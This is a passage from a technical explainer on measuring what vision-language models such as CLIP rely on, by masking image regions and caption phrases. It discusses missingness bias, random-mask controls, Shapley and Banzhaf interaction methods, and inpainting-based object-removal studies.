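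ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 even when patches were blacked out, and dropping the patches entirely helped it further, so its advantage came partly from its design. Training also matters, because ResNet-50 lost much of its bias after Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half the patches blacked out.

The crossword example probably exaggerates the problem for caption experiments, which usually cover an object with one box. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) also blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and averaged its accuracy over all amounts of masking. The average was 18 percent when they removed patches at random and, unexpectedly, higher when they removed the most important ones first, at 34 percent. Important patches tend to lie next to each other, and one connected black area looks less like a crossword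 than scattered squares do.

### A visible tumour and the answer "healthy"

A vision transformer can still have a strong missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to recognize tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified a complete scan as "tumor", and did so again when only some of the relevant areas were visible. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas instead, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions also shifted towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

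To measure the bias over a whole dataset, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network chooses each label with and without masks. If P(c) is the share of complete images that receive label c and P′(c) the share of masked ones, then

bias = sum over all labels c of P′(c) · log [P′(c) / P(c)]

This bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence applied to label frequencies. Suppose a network labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only 20 percent of the masked ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

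The measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking turns ten "tumor" answers into "healthy" and ten "healthy" answers into "tumor", the frequencies stay the same and the bias is 0. It can also count a sensible answer as bias. The masks in this study hid up to fifteen sixteenths of the image and must often have covered the tumour, in which case "healthy" is a reasonable answer.

### A linear correction

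Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without changing the network. They took its raw output z for a masked image, a list with one value per label, and transformed it:

corrected z = W z + b

W is a square table of weights and b is a list of offsets. The researchers chose both so that the corrected output for a masked image would favour the label the network gave the complete image. With four labels, W and b contain only 20 numbers (16 weights and 4 offsets). The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

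The table shows the bias on three medical image collections. Blocking attention keeps the visible patches from using information from the hidden ones, which is close to dropping the hidden patches.

| Bias | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention to hidden patches blocked | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
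| Network retrained on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Linear correction | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The linear correction did better than retraining on two of these collections, and on seven of eight when text and tabular data are included. But it had an advantage, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each fraction of the input hidden and used a single retrained network for all fractions. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

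The other rows are more relevant to choosing a fill. Replacing black with the average colour almost halved the bias for chest X-rays but more than doubled it for breast tissue, so neither colour is neutral in general. Blocking attention reduced the bias only slightly for two collections and increased it for the third, which is hard to reconcile with the success of dropped patches on ImageNet. Medical images vary less than ImageNet photographs, and Sridhar and colleagues say that nobody knows how the bias depends on the variety of images or the network's design.

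The correction needs the model's raw outputs for pairs of complete and masked inputs, which some companies don't provide. It can overfit when there are many labels, and a linear formula may not suit every kind of model. A more basic problem for ablation is that the correction is fitted to restore the original answer even when the mask hides the evidence for it. Correcting matching scores this way would undo part of the drop caused by losing the motorcycle, along with the drop caused by the grey box. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to fit the correction on masks that hide nothing the caption mentions.

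### What each fill removes and adds

Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the effect of a mask to three things: the content it removes, the colour it adds and its shape. An ablation is meant to measure only the effect of the removed content.

| Fill | What it removes | What it adds or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | Everything inside the region | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Grey pixels | Everything inside the region | A flat shape, usually with less contrast |
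| Average vector | The region's own vector | An artificial vector, and traces of the object in neighbouring vectors |
| Blur | Fine detail | A smooth patch with the object's rough shape and colours |
| Dropped patches | The patches, if dropped before the encoder combines them | A gap whose place and size the model may detect |
| Generated background | The object, if the editing works | New content, and sometimes traces of the edit |

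A black mask can resemble something real. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, black masks made ResNet-50 mistake the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for the black grouse. Grey masks did better overall. When they covered random patches, average accuracy was 24 percent, compared with 18 percent for black masks. Blur causes less missingness bias than a flat colour, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the subjects of images they had blurred completely. A blurred motorcycle may therefore still match the word "motorcycle".

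The ranking of fills changes with the model and the task. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of removing the whole image on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that generates text. For 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in images, it measured how far the answer probabilities were from those for the question alone. Blocking attention to the image came closest, with a divergence of 0.37. Average vectors gave 1.38, black pixels 2.72, blur 3.14 and grey pixels 3.27.

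Part of this distance is a sensible response, since a grey picture is good evidence that there is no dog in it, whereas a model without a picture has to guess. It is still a problem for ablation, because the model is treating the fill as image content. But the fills largely agreed on comparisons between images. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ranked the 100 cases by how strongly the text rather than the image drove the answer, and each of the other five fills gave nearly the same order as blocked attention (rank correlations of at least 0.947). An experimenter can therefore trust a comparison made with one fill throughout more than the size of any single drop.

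### The outline shows where the object was

Even a mask in a perfectly neutral colour has a visible outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a black cut-out that follows the edges of a pair of sunglasses, hiding every pixel of them but still looking like sunglasses. To test whether ResNet-50 used such shapes, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners, so that the mask covered the same area without a recognizable outline. They compared accuracy for the intact and broken masks, and did the same with their own method, which keeps the mask's shape and colour out of the network's calculations. For sunglasses and obelisks, the intact mask lowered accuracy much less with black or grey than with their method. ResNet-50 was probably recognizing the cut-outs, though colour may have helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

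A rectangular mask hides an object's exact outline but still shows its approximate position and size. A wide box under a seated rider could cover a motorcycle or a horse, but is unlikely to cover a knife. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case, where the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A classifier trained on images with the object masked can answer from the mask's position. In a caption experiment, such leakage would make the model seem to rely on the object less than it does.

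Rong and colleagues recommend fills that make the mask hard to find. High-quality generated background should do this, but the generator may redraw what the mask covered. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. Edits can also leave traces. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo and Guo (2026) removed essential parts of objects from images and trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Qwen3-VL-8B. The classifier separated edited from original images with a score of 0.89 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it couldn't show whether those values reflected the missing part or the editing.

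### Masked images in CLIP

Research on segmentation, which assigns each pixel of an image to an object, provides some direct evidence about CLIP. Several segmentation methods cut out a region, leaving blank areas around it, and then use CLIP to classify the region. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022) reports that these blank areas produce inputs that don't occur in natural images and make CLIP perform worse. *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration* (2023) adds that the shape of the blank area also interferes with CLIP's predictions.

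Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, blacked out image backgrounds and kept only half of the patches. CLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 79.9 to 48.2 percent. A method that also discards half the patches but blacks nothing out reached 79.7 percent, so the number of patches can't explain the drop. The black pixels may have caused the drop, but the mask also removed the background, and the automatic procedure for finding the object must sometimes have hidden the wrong part.

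A mask can also raise CLIP's score. *Learning to Generate Text-grounded Mask for Open-world Semantic Segmentation* (2022) shows examples in which the score for the correct text tended to increase after masking, especially when the original image was cluttered, probably because the mask removed distractions. An experimenter therefore can't assume that every mask lowers the score by a fixed amount, and has to measure the effect on the images in the study.

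### Subtracting the effect of a random mask

The usual way to measure it is to move the mask. The experimenter hides the object, then hides regions of the same size at random places in the same image, using the same fill. Suppose the scores, which are invented, come out as follows:

| Image | Matching score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.30 | |
| Random region hidden (average) | 0.27 | 0.03 |
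| Object hidden | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Hiding any region of this size costs 0.03 on average, so only half of the drop of 0.06 is left to attribute to the object:

(0.30 − 0.24) − (0.30 − 0.27) = 0.27 − 0.24 = 0.03

The score of the complete image cancels out, so the control compares two masked images, one with the object visible and one with it hidden. Both are equally unusual inputs for the model. Expressed as a linear correction, the control adds an offset of 0.03 to the score of the image with the object hidden.

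The spread of the random-mask scores matters as well as their average. If the scores for twenty random regions all lie between 0.26 and 0.28, 0.24 falls clearly below all of them. If they range from 0.22 to 0.30, some random masks lower the score more than hiding the object does, and the remaining 0.03 means little.

The subtraction assumes that the mask itself has the same effect in both places, and that the random region contains nothing important to the caption. The second assumption fails if the region contains another entity that the caption names. Suppose a third of the random masks cover the man on the motorcycle and give a score of 0.23, while the others cover only background and give 0.29. The average is still 0.27. But hiding background alone lowers the score by just 0.01, so 0.05 of the drop from masking the motorcycle should be attributed to the motorcycle itself, not 0.03. Excluding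 random regions that overlap with any named entity solves this, provided the experimenter knows where all the named entities are.

Placing the control box over plain sky causes the opposite error. The box removes almost no detail, so after the subtraction, the general effect of losing detail is still counted as part of the object's effect. If the sky is grey, a grey box is nearly invisible and the control measures almost nothing. It would help to choose control regions with about as much texture as the object and at about the same distance from the centre, since CLIP seems to represent objects near the edge more weakly.

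Some backgrounds affect the score even if the caption doesn't mention them. Zawish and Davy report that in pictures of birds on water or land, background patches match "a photo of a bird" better than the bird does. A random mask over the water could then lower the score a lot and make the bird look unimportant. But their finding follows partly from their procedure, which for these pictures defines the object as whichever part matches the text less well.

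In a cluttered image, random masks might raise the average score to 0.31. The object's share under the formula would then be 0.07, more than the whole drop of 0.06. That share is correct only if the box over the object also hid distractions.

One way to check how much such cases matter is to leave them out. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) studied whether vision models see faces in objects, and used background crops from the same images as controls. Leaving out 40 mostly white crops, or 26 in which a detector found a person, changed the results by no more than about two percentage points. The study had to skip 99 images to find 400 with enough room for a background crop. A random-mask control also needs enough room outside the object. If a motorcycle fills more than half of the photograph, every other region of that size overlaps with it, so a clean comparison isn't possible.

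## Averaging over many masks to credit words, regions and their pairs

Even if a mask affected the score only by hiding what is under it, hiding one thing at a time could be misleading. Suppose a photograph shows two motorcycles, and CLIP needs only one of them to match "a motorcycle" in the caption. With invented numbers, the score is 0.30 with both visible, 0.30 with either one hidden, and 0.22 with both hidden. Hiding either motorcycle alone doesn't lower the score, so neither seems to matter, although together they account for 0.08.

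A drop in the score doesn't show which word the hidden region supported. Covering a single motorcycle may lower the score because the region matched "a motorcycle", but it may also have helped with "rides" or "road". Scoring many combinations of visible and hidden parts helps with both problems.

### The part of the score that needs both phrase and region

For one phrase and one region there are four combinations. Writing v for the matching score, the interaction is

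interaction = v(both) − v(phrase only) − v(region only) + v(neither)

"Phrase only" means the caption mentions the motorcycle while a mask hides it in the image. "Region only" means the motorcycle is visible but the caption doesn't mention it. The scores are again invented.

| | Motorcycle visible | Motorcycle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Caption with "a motorcycle" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Caption without it | 0.24 | 0.21 |

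The interaction is 0.30 − 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.05. Hiding the motorcycle lowers the score by 0.08 when the caption mentions it and by 0.03 when it doesn't, so 0.05 of the larger drop depends on the phrase. Removing the phrase gives the same difference, since it lowers the score by 0.06 when the motorcycle is visible and by 0.01 when it is hidden.

Some rival explanations cancel out in this calculation. If a grey box lowers the score of every caption by 0.02, both numbers in the right-hand column fall by 0.02 and the interaction stays at 0.05. A fixed penalty for broken grammar cancels in the same way, since it lowers both numbers in the bottom row.

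For a contrastive encoder, a little algebra shows when this works. Let t and t′ be the caption's vectors with and without the phrase, and x and x′ the image's vectors with the region visible and hidden, all scaled to length 1. Then

interaction = (t − t′) · (x − x′)

The interaction is positive if removing the phrase and hiding the region move the two vectors in similar directions. The grey box itself also moves the image vector, but this affects the interaction only if the movement is along the direction in which the phrase moves the caption vector. The box should therefore distort the interaction little when the phrase is "a motorcycle" and more when it is "a grey wall".

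The formula also works for two regions. For the two motorcycles it gives 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.22 = −0.08, and a negative value is typical of cues that can replace each other. With three motorcycles, hiding any two would still leave one visible, so the interaction of each pair would be zero. The experimenter has to vary the rest of the input as well to detect this redundancy.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies the same four-way comparison to the whole image and the whole text of a classifier's input. It replaces the image or text with an alternative instead of masking it, which avoids grey boxes but makes the result depend on the choice of alternatives. The method keeps the sign of each effect, so it can show when the image alone counts against the model's answer.

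### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among the players who earned it together. Here the players are pieces of the input and the payout is the matching score. Starting with everything masked, we reveal the pieces one by one and record how much each changes the score. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Whichever of the two motorcycles is revealed first raises the score by 0.08 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.04.

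*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the standard formula. For piece j out of n pieces, it is

φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that a random order reveals exactly the pieces in S before j. The second is the change in score from revealing j when those pieces are already visible.

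The values always add up to the difference between the scores for the complete and fully masked inputs. In the table above, the phrase receives (0.01 + 0.06)/2 = 0.035 and the region (0.03 + 0.08)/2 = 0.055, which add up to 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. Each value includes half of the interaction, so one can't tell from the two values alone that more than half of the 0.09 arises only when phrase and region are present together.

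### How much of the score comes from the text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure how strongly a model relies on text and how strongly on images. Earlier studies had often measured how much accuracy falls when one of the two is missing, but that doesn't work for matching. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will also reject it for a blank image, so its accuracy stays the same and the image seems unimportant.

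MM-SHAP splits the image into patches, usually 16, and the caption into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It hides a token by replacing it with a mask token, and a patch by setting its pixels to zero. For LXMERT, it zeroes the pixels before the object detector runs, so neighbouring regions can't leak information about a hidden patch. A typical COCO image-caption pair has about 40 patches and tokens in total, which can be masked in around a trillion combinations, so the method estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of 81 combinations.

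It then adds up the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs:

text share = sum of |φⱼ| over text tokens / sum of |φⱼ| over text tokens and image patches

The image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs because they want to know if a model uses a piece at all, whether the piece raises or lowers the score.

The table compares CLIP and LXMERT with ALBEF, which first encodes image and text separately and then combines them in shared layers. The results are for 1,500 COCO images, each paired with its own caption and with a random one. The last column shows how often each model scored an image's own caption above the random one.

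| | Text share, right caption | Text share, random caption | Right caption ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | 99.5% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 99.3% |
| ALBEF, further trained for image search on COCO | 63.4% | 54.3% | 99.8% |
| ALBEF, further trained to answer questions | 64.1% | 62.8% | 33.4% |

On matching captions, LXMERT relied mostly on the image and ALBEF mostly on the text. A similar pattern appeared on VALSE, a benchmark whose false captions differ from the true ones in a word or phrase. The text share there averaged 50.7 percent for CLIP, 41.9 percent for LXMERT, and 56 to 62 percent for four versions of ALBEF. So the models don't all neglect the same kind of input, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

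But a model's share can change with the caption. LXMERT's rose from 35.5 to 62.8 percent when the caption was wrong. The share also doesn't measure how good the model is. The two versions of ALBEF in the table have almost the same share for matching captions, yet one ranks the captions almost perfectly and the other does worse than guessing.

CLIP's even balance is limited evidence that it relies equally on text and images, because noise could also produce it. Estimates from 81 combinations are noisy, and MM-SHAP ignores their signs, so noise is counted as influence. If a patch has no effect and its estimated values in two examples are +0.01 and −0.01, it counts as 0.01 both times. Errors of this kind don't average out over a dataset, although Parcalabescu and Frank argue that sampling errors do. MM-SHAP also keeps the numbers of patches and tokens roughly similar, so pure noise would give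 a text share near 50 percent. Noise doesn't as easily explain why the text shares for LXMERT and ALBEF differ from 50 percent.

Patch size matters too. If one half of an object adds 0.04 to the score and the other half subtracts 0.03, they count as 0.07 when they are separate patches but as 0.01 when they form a single patch.

Treating the whole image as one piece and the whole text as another avoids both problems, because the Shapley values then need only four scores and no sampling. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate text, measuring how much less probable the model's own response becomes when its inputs are masked. It uses the result to correct methods that rank words and patches in one list, which tend to rank the patches too low. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but the ten pieces that two existing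 methods ranked as most important included no image patches before the correction and seven after it.

### What a share can't tell about a single word

In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples, the false caption names a keyboard that the photograph doesn't show. CLIP scores the true caption only slightly higher, at 30.3 against 29.9. The Shapley value of "keyboard" is positive for both CLIP and LXMERT, so the word raises the score even though it is wrong. Only ALBEF gives it a negative value. The text share doesn't reflect this difference, because it would be the same if the word's value had the opposite sign.

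Benova, Gregor and Gatt (2024), in *CV-Probes*, therefore looked at the signed value of one word, the verb. They paired captions such as "A woman begs for money in the street" with similar pictures in which nobody is begging, such as one of a woman sitting in the street with a cup. A model that checks the verb against the picture should give the verb a negative value. The table shows the verb's average value for three models that output a match probability, with separate averages for pairs the model wrongly accepted and pairs it rightly rejected.

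| | Text share, accepted | Text share, rejected | Verb's value, accepted | Verb's value, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 88.5% | 72.6% | 0.305 | −0.032 |
| BLIP2 | 65.2% | 56.1% | 0.129 | −0.013 |
| FLAVA | 45.9% | 45.4% | 0.152 | 0.139 |

A balanced text share does not show that a model checks the words against the image. FLAVA has the most balanced share, but the verb in the caption raises its match probability even when it rejects the caption. On all such pairs in the dataset, with captions shortened in the same way, FLAVA correctly rejected only 13 percent, while BLIP, which relies far more on text, rejected 74 percent.

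The difference between the accepted and rejected columns is weaker evidence than it seems. Shapley values sum to the match probability minus a baseline, so pairs with a high probability must have higher values somewhere, and the verb is one of only a few words in each caption. The analysis also covers just 50 samples. The values near zero for rejected pairs are stronger evidence, because the false verb should have been the main reason for rejecting them.

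Even a correct signed value for "motorcycle" doesn't show whether the model matched the word to the motorcycle or to a road sign with a picture of one. Determining that requires a value for each pair of word and patch.

### Fitting a value to every pair

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, developed FIxLIP, which averages over many masks to credit words, image regions and their pairs. *MultiSHAP* (2025) takes a similar approach with Shapley values and works with any model that accepts masked inputs, whereas FIxLIP is specifically for contrastive encoders.

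FIxLIP first records the matching score v(M) for many random masks, where M is the set of image patches and text tokens left visible. It fills hidden patches with a uniform colour and hides text tokens by blocking attention to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions.

The method then looks for a simple formula that predicts these scores:

v(M) ≈ e₀ + sum of eⱼ over all visible pieces j + sum of eⱼₖ over all visible pairs j, k

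The constant e₀ stands for the fully masked input, eⱼ for what piece j adds by itself, and eⱼₖ for what j and k add only when both are present. With one phrase and one region, the formula fits exactly. In the motorcycle table, e₀ is 0.21, the phrase adds 0.01, the region adds 0.03 and the pair adds 0.05, for a total of 0.30. With dozens of pieces, the formula will have errors, partly because some effects need three or more pieces. FIxLIP chooses the values that minimize the average squared error.

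A parameter p, the probability that each piece stays visible in a random mask, determines which masks count most. At p = 0.5, all masks count equally, so a typical mask hides about half of the input. At p = 0.7, a typical mask hides 30 percent, so the formula fits lightly masked inputs better. Baniecki and colleagues recommend higher values because heavily masked pictures and captions are unlike the model's training data. Even at p = 0.7, missingness bias probably affects many of the scores.

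The fitted value eⱼₖ is a weighted Banzhaf interaction, which is the same four-way difference as in the motorcycle table, averaged over random masks of everything else. This averaging lets the method detect three interchangeable motorcycles, because some masks hide the third motorcycle and the other two then show their negative interaction.

Single pieces also have Banzhaf values, which differ from Shapley values in how they weight the masks. The Shapley value gives every number of visible pieces the same total weight, so nearly empty images count as much as half-masked ones. The Banzhaf value averages over masks that keep each of the other pieces with probability p. One disadvantage is that Banzhaf values needn't add up to the total. In the motorcycle table, at p = 0.7, the phrase's value is 0.01 + 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.045 and the region's is 0.065. They sum to 0.11, more than the total of 0.09.

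### Getting a million scores from two thousand runs

The formula has many unknowns. If a version of CLIP cuts the image into 196 patches and the caption has 30 tokens, there are 226 pieces and 226 · 225/2 = 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of these link a patch to a token, while 19,110 link two patches and 435 link two tokens.

CLIP encodes images and text separately, so FIxLIP can encode m masked images and m masked captions, then compare every image with every caption to get m² scores. A thousand of each yields a million scores from two thousand encoder runs. This made generating the scores more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. Cross-encoders can't use this method because they process each image and caption together.

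The million scores contain less information than a million independent ones, because each masked image appears in a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound showing that, in the worst case, the scores are only as informative as about 500 independent ones, although in practice they should usually be much more informative.

For the version with 196 patches, even this was not enough to fit all pairs. Baniecki and colleagues fitted either the 2,556 pairs among the 72 pieces with the largest individual values, or only pairs of a patch and a token. The first shortcut can bring back the original problem, since two interchangeable cues may both have small individual values and be left out.

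In one image, captioned as a doll between two parking meters, the strongest pair was, surprisingly, the text token "doll" and a patch showing the word "dollar". Covering only the doll would not have revealed this. In another image, the words "white" and "bird" had strong positive interactions with the one patch that showed a bird next to an elephant, yet removing the bird could have raised the overall score. So CLIP can link a phrase to the right place even if the phrase adds little to the score or lowers it.

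### Pointing at the right photograph

To test whether pairs are credited correctly, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and wrote a caption that named the contents of one to four of them, such as a cat, a tractor, a banana and a ball. The word "cat" should have positive interactions with patches from the cat photograph and negative ones with the other patches. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the correct sign for its word and patch, and a random explanation gets 0.25. The table shows averages over 500 inputs for CLIP ViT-B/32.

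| Objects named in the caption | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one gradient-based map) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values of single pieces | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Gradient-based pairs (Moeller and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first two methods score low mostly because they give each patch a single value, which is used for every word in the caption. If all the values are positive, such a map can score at most 0.50 with two names, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four, and Grad-ECLIP is close to these limits. The test therefore confirms that values for single pieces can't show which word goes with which region, but it doesn't show that Grad-ECLIP marks the wrong parts of the image.

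Of the two methods that assign values to pairs, FIxLIP did better with one object and the gradient-based method did better with several. The collages are an easy test for both because the objects are in separate photographs with clear borders. A photograph of a man on a motorcycle would be much harder because the two overlap.

Baniecki and colleagues also used the game to compare CLIP with SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive encoder from Google. In the smallest versions, SigLIP-2 scored 0.89 to 0.90 and CLIP scored 0.81 to 0.85. With finer patches, SigLIP-2 scored 0.86 to 0.88 and CLIP scored 0.81 to 0.82. The comparison included no CLIP model in the largest size, where SigLIP-2 did no better than the original SigLIP.

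The comparison between the smallest versions of CLIP and SigLIP-2 may not be quite fair. The CLIP model cuts the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, so if the four photographs are equally large, the patches in the middle row and column each show parts of two or more of them. SigLIP-2 uses an 8 by 8 grid, which fits the borders exactly. The versions with finer patches both use a 14 by 14 grid, which also fits, and SigLIP-2 still led by 5 to 7 points. The pointing game can't show whether this lead arises because SigLIP-2 links words to the right places more reliably or because its scores are easier to describe with a formula that has only single and pairwise terms.

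### Whether deletion curves are a fair judge

The other main test uses deletion and insertion curves. A deletion curve shows how the matching score falls as the experimenter hides the pieces an explanation ranks highest, and an insertion curve shows how the score rises as the experimenter adds those pieces to an empty input. A large area between the curves means the highest-ranked pieces matter for the score.

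On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP achieved a larger area than Grad-ECLIP and the gradient-based pair scores. It also found combinations that score lower than a fully masked input, including one where the caption still mentioned a smiling man and a child while their faces were hidden. Baniecki and colleagues also checked how well each explanation predicts the order of the scores for random masks. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the methods not based on masking.

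However, FIxLIP learned its values from masked inputs, and the curves plot scores for inputs masked in the same way. The gradient-based methods never used such inputs. The results suggest that this gave FIxLIP an advantage, since each version did best on masks like those used to fit it. The version with p = 0.7 did best while less than half of the input was hidden, and the version with p = 0.3 did best after that.

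In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues ranked more than 15 explanation methods for ResNet-50 by their deletion curves, and the order changed considerably with the choice of fill. They also proved that this happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If two inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have weights 1 and 3, setting each to zero changes the output by 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, so the first seems more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second seems more important. Each fill favours methods that define importance in a matching way. For example, filling with zeros favours methods that themselves hide parts of the input with zeros.

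Insertion curves gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more trustworthy. An insertion curve starts from an empty image, and 80 percent of its score came from images very unlike normal ones. A method can therefore do well by quickly making the image look normal again.

How well the gradient-based pairs perform also depends heavily on the exact test. Moeller and colleagues ran a deletion test that removed only image patches, and their method produced the steepest fall of those compared. It did poorly in the test by Baniecki and colleagues, which also removes words. They suspect this is because the method has no values for single pieces or for pairs within the text or the image.

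The curves are still a direct test of whether FIxLIP's formula predicts what happens when parts of the input are hidden, which is its purpose. But they are a poor basis for ranking FIxLIP against methods built for something else, and they can't show what CLIP relies on when nothing is hidden. The evidence would be more convincing if values fitted with one fill also predicted the scores under another, for example with generated background instead of a uniform colour and with words deleted outright.

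### Back to whole phrases

FIxLIP assigns values to tokens, which are often smaller than words. This is a serious problem in medicine. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Some random masks hide "dle" but leave "sad" visible, giving the text an unrelated meaning. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) solve this by hiding or showing related tokens together.

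They tried grouping tokens into words, into noun phrases, and into larger units that join a word with everything that modifies it. They found the phrases with spaCy, which Cafagna and colleagues had used to delete noun phrases from captions for CLIP. When tokens are grouped into noun phrases, each mask ablates one or more whole phrases in the caption. The value for a phrase and a patch is then the four-way difference for that phrase, averaged over many versions of the remaining caption and image.

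On 128 short captions of medical images, the formula predicted the order of the masked scores with a median rank correlation of nearly 0.9 for both noun phrases and the larger units, higher than for single tokens. The area between the deletion and insertion curves was 0.79 for the larger units and 0.73 for tokens, a small difference given standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34. On captions of more than 30 words, tokens did slightly better on this measure. Rymarski and colleagues attribute this to the model's scattered responses to background details and adverbs, which grouping leaves out. If so, the token version describes the model more accurately, though it is harder to read.

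For long captions, they rely more on adjusted R², which measures how well the formula fits but subtracts a penalty for each value it has to estimate. Grouping reduced the number of pieces from more than 70 to fewer than 15 and gave a much higher adjusted R². Without the penalty, the methods fit about equally well. But the penalty should be small if the calculation used all 50,000 masked inputs. Seventy pieces have about 2,500 values to estimate, which would lower an R² of 0.70 only to about 0.68. The large difference suggests that the calculation used far fewer inputs, in which case it reflects the sample size more than the model.

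The benefit is clearest in single examples. With separate words, the explanation did not distinguish the right kidney from the left in a scan, but it linked the phrase "the right kidney" to the correct one. In a breast scan, an arrow pointing to a nodule mattered more for the word "nodule" than the nodule itself did, so BiomedCLIP seems to use marks added by doctors.

Grouping words has drawbacks too. A value for "the right kidney" doesn't show whether "right" made any difference, and the parser sometimes splits phrases in the wrong place, as when it separated "breast" from "nodule". The image is also still divided into square patches, which rarely coincide with objects. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) addresses this by using CLIP's patch vectors to group similar patches and hiding each group as a whole. On COCO image search, this improved the deletion score more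 than twofold over earlier methods, though again in a test that favors methods based on masking.

Grouping words into phrases and patches into regions would make sampling unnecessary for short captions. "A man rides a motorcycle on a road" has three noun phrases, a verb and a preposition, so there are 32 ways to keep or remove them. If the photograph is divided into six regions, there are 64 versions of the image. CLIP would need only 96 encoder runs, one for each version of the caption or image, to score all 2,048 pairs. An experimenter could then calculate the interaction of every phrase with every region exactly.

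## Erasing objects with generated background: what 19 models and 227 people then describe

A grey box shows viewers that something is hidden. Inpainting avoids this by replacing the region with generated background, so the object seems never to have been there. People can then view the edited picture as they would any photograph, which makes it possible to compare their descriptions with those of models.

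Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, erased objects one at a time from photographs. They asked 227 people and 19 models to describe the original and edited versions, and measured how much the descriptions changed. One photograph shows a white bird and a much smaller fishing rod. Without the rod, people wrote about "a bunch of trash" instead of "fishing equipment", so the rod was the most important object for them, but it wasn't for any of the 19 models.

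### How the objects disappear

The photographs come from OSIE, a collection of 700 scenes made for research on eye movements. GPT-4o, instructed to leave out background such as sky, sea and ground, listed the objects in each scene twice and merged the two lists. SAM3, a model that outlines the things named in a text prompt, then drew a mask for each object.

Wen and colleagues removed duplicate masks and merged masks with the same label that were less than 30 pixels apart, so that candles arranged in a heart count as one object. They discarded masks that covered more than 30 percent of the image, because an image editor has to invent too much of the picture when it erases something that large. They then enlarged each remaining mask slightly, coloured it red and told Google's image editor Nano Banana 2 to remove only the object under it.

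Two people checked every edited image, and the researchers discarded those in which the object remained. They kept scenes with three to six usable versions, which left 307 scenes and 1,306 edited images.

Because of these exclusions, the results apply to small and medium-sized things in the foreground, not to the fields, walls and floors that often identify a scene. In the photograph of a man riding a motorcycle on a road, for example, the road would be excluded as background, and the motorcycle would be too large if it filled a third of the picture.

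### Importance as a change in descriptions

People and models received the same instruction, which was to give their "best guess of what might be happening" in one sentence and leave out objects that don't help explain the scene. Each model wrote five descriptions of every image.

Nobody saw two versions of the same scene, since a person who had seen the fishing rod might still think of fishing after it was gone. A separate group of about ten people described each version. Wen and colleagues dropped 62 of the 16,665 descriptions because they had too little in common with other people's descriptions of the same image, leaving 16,603.

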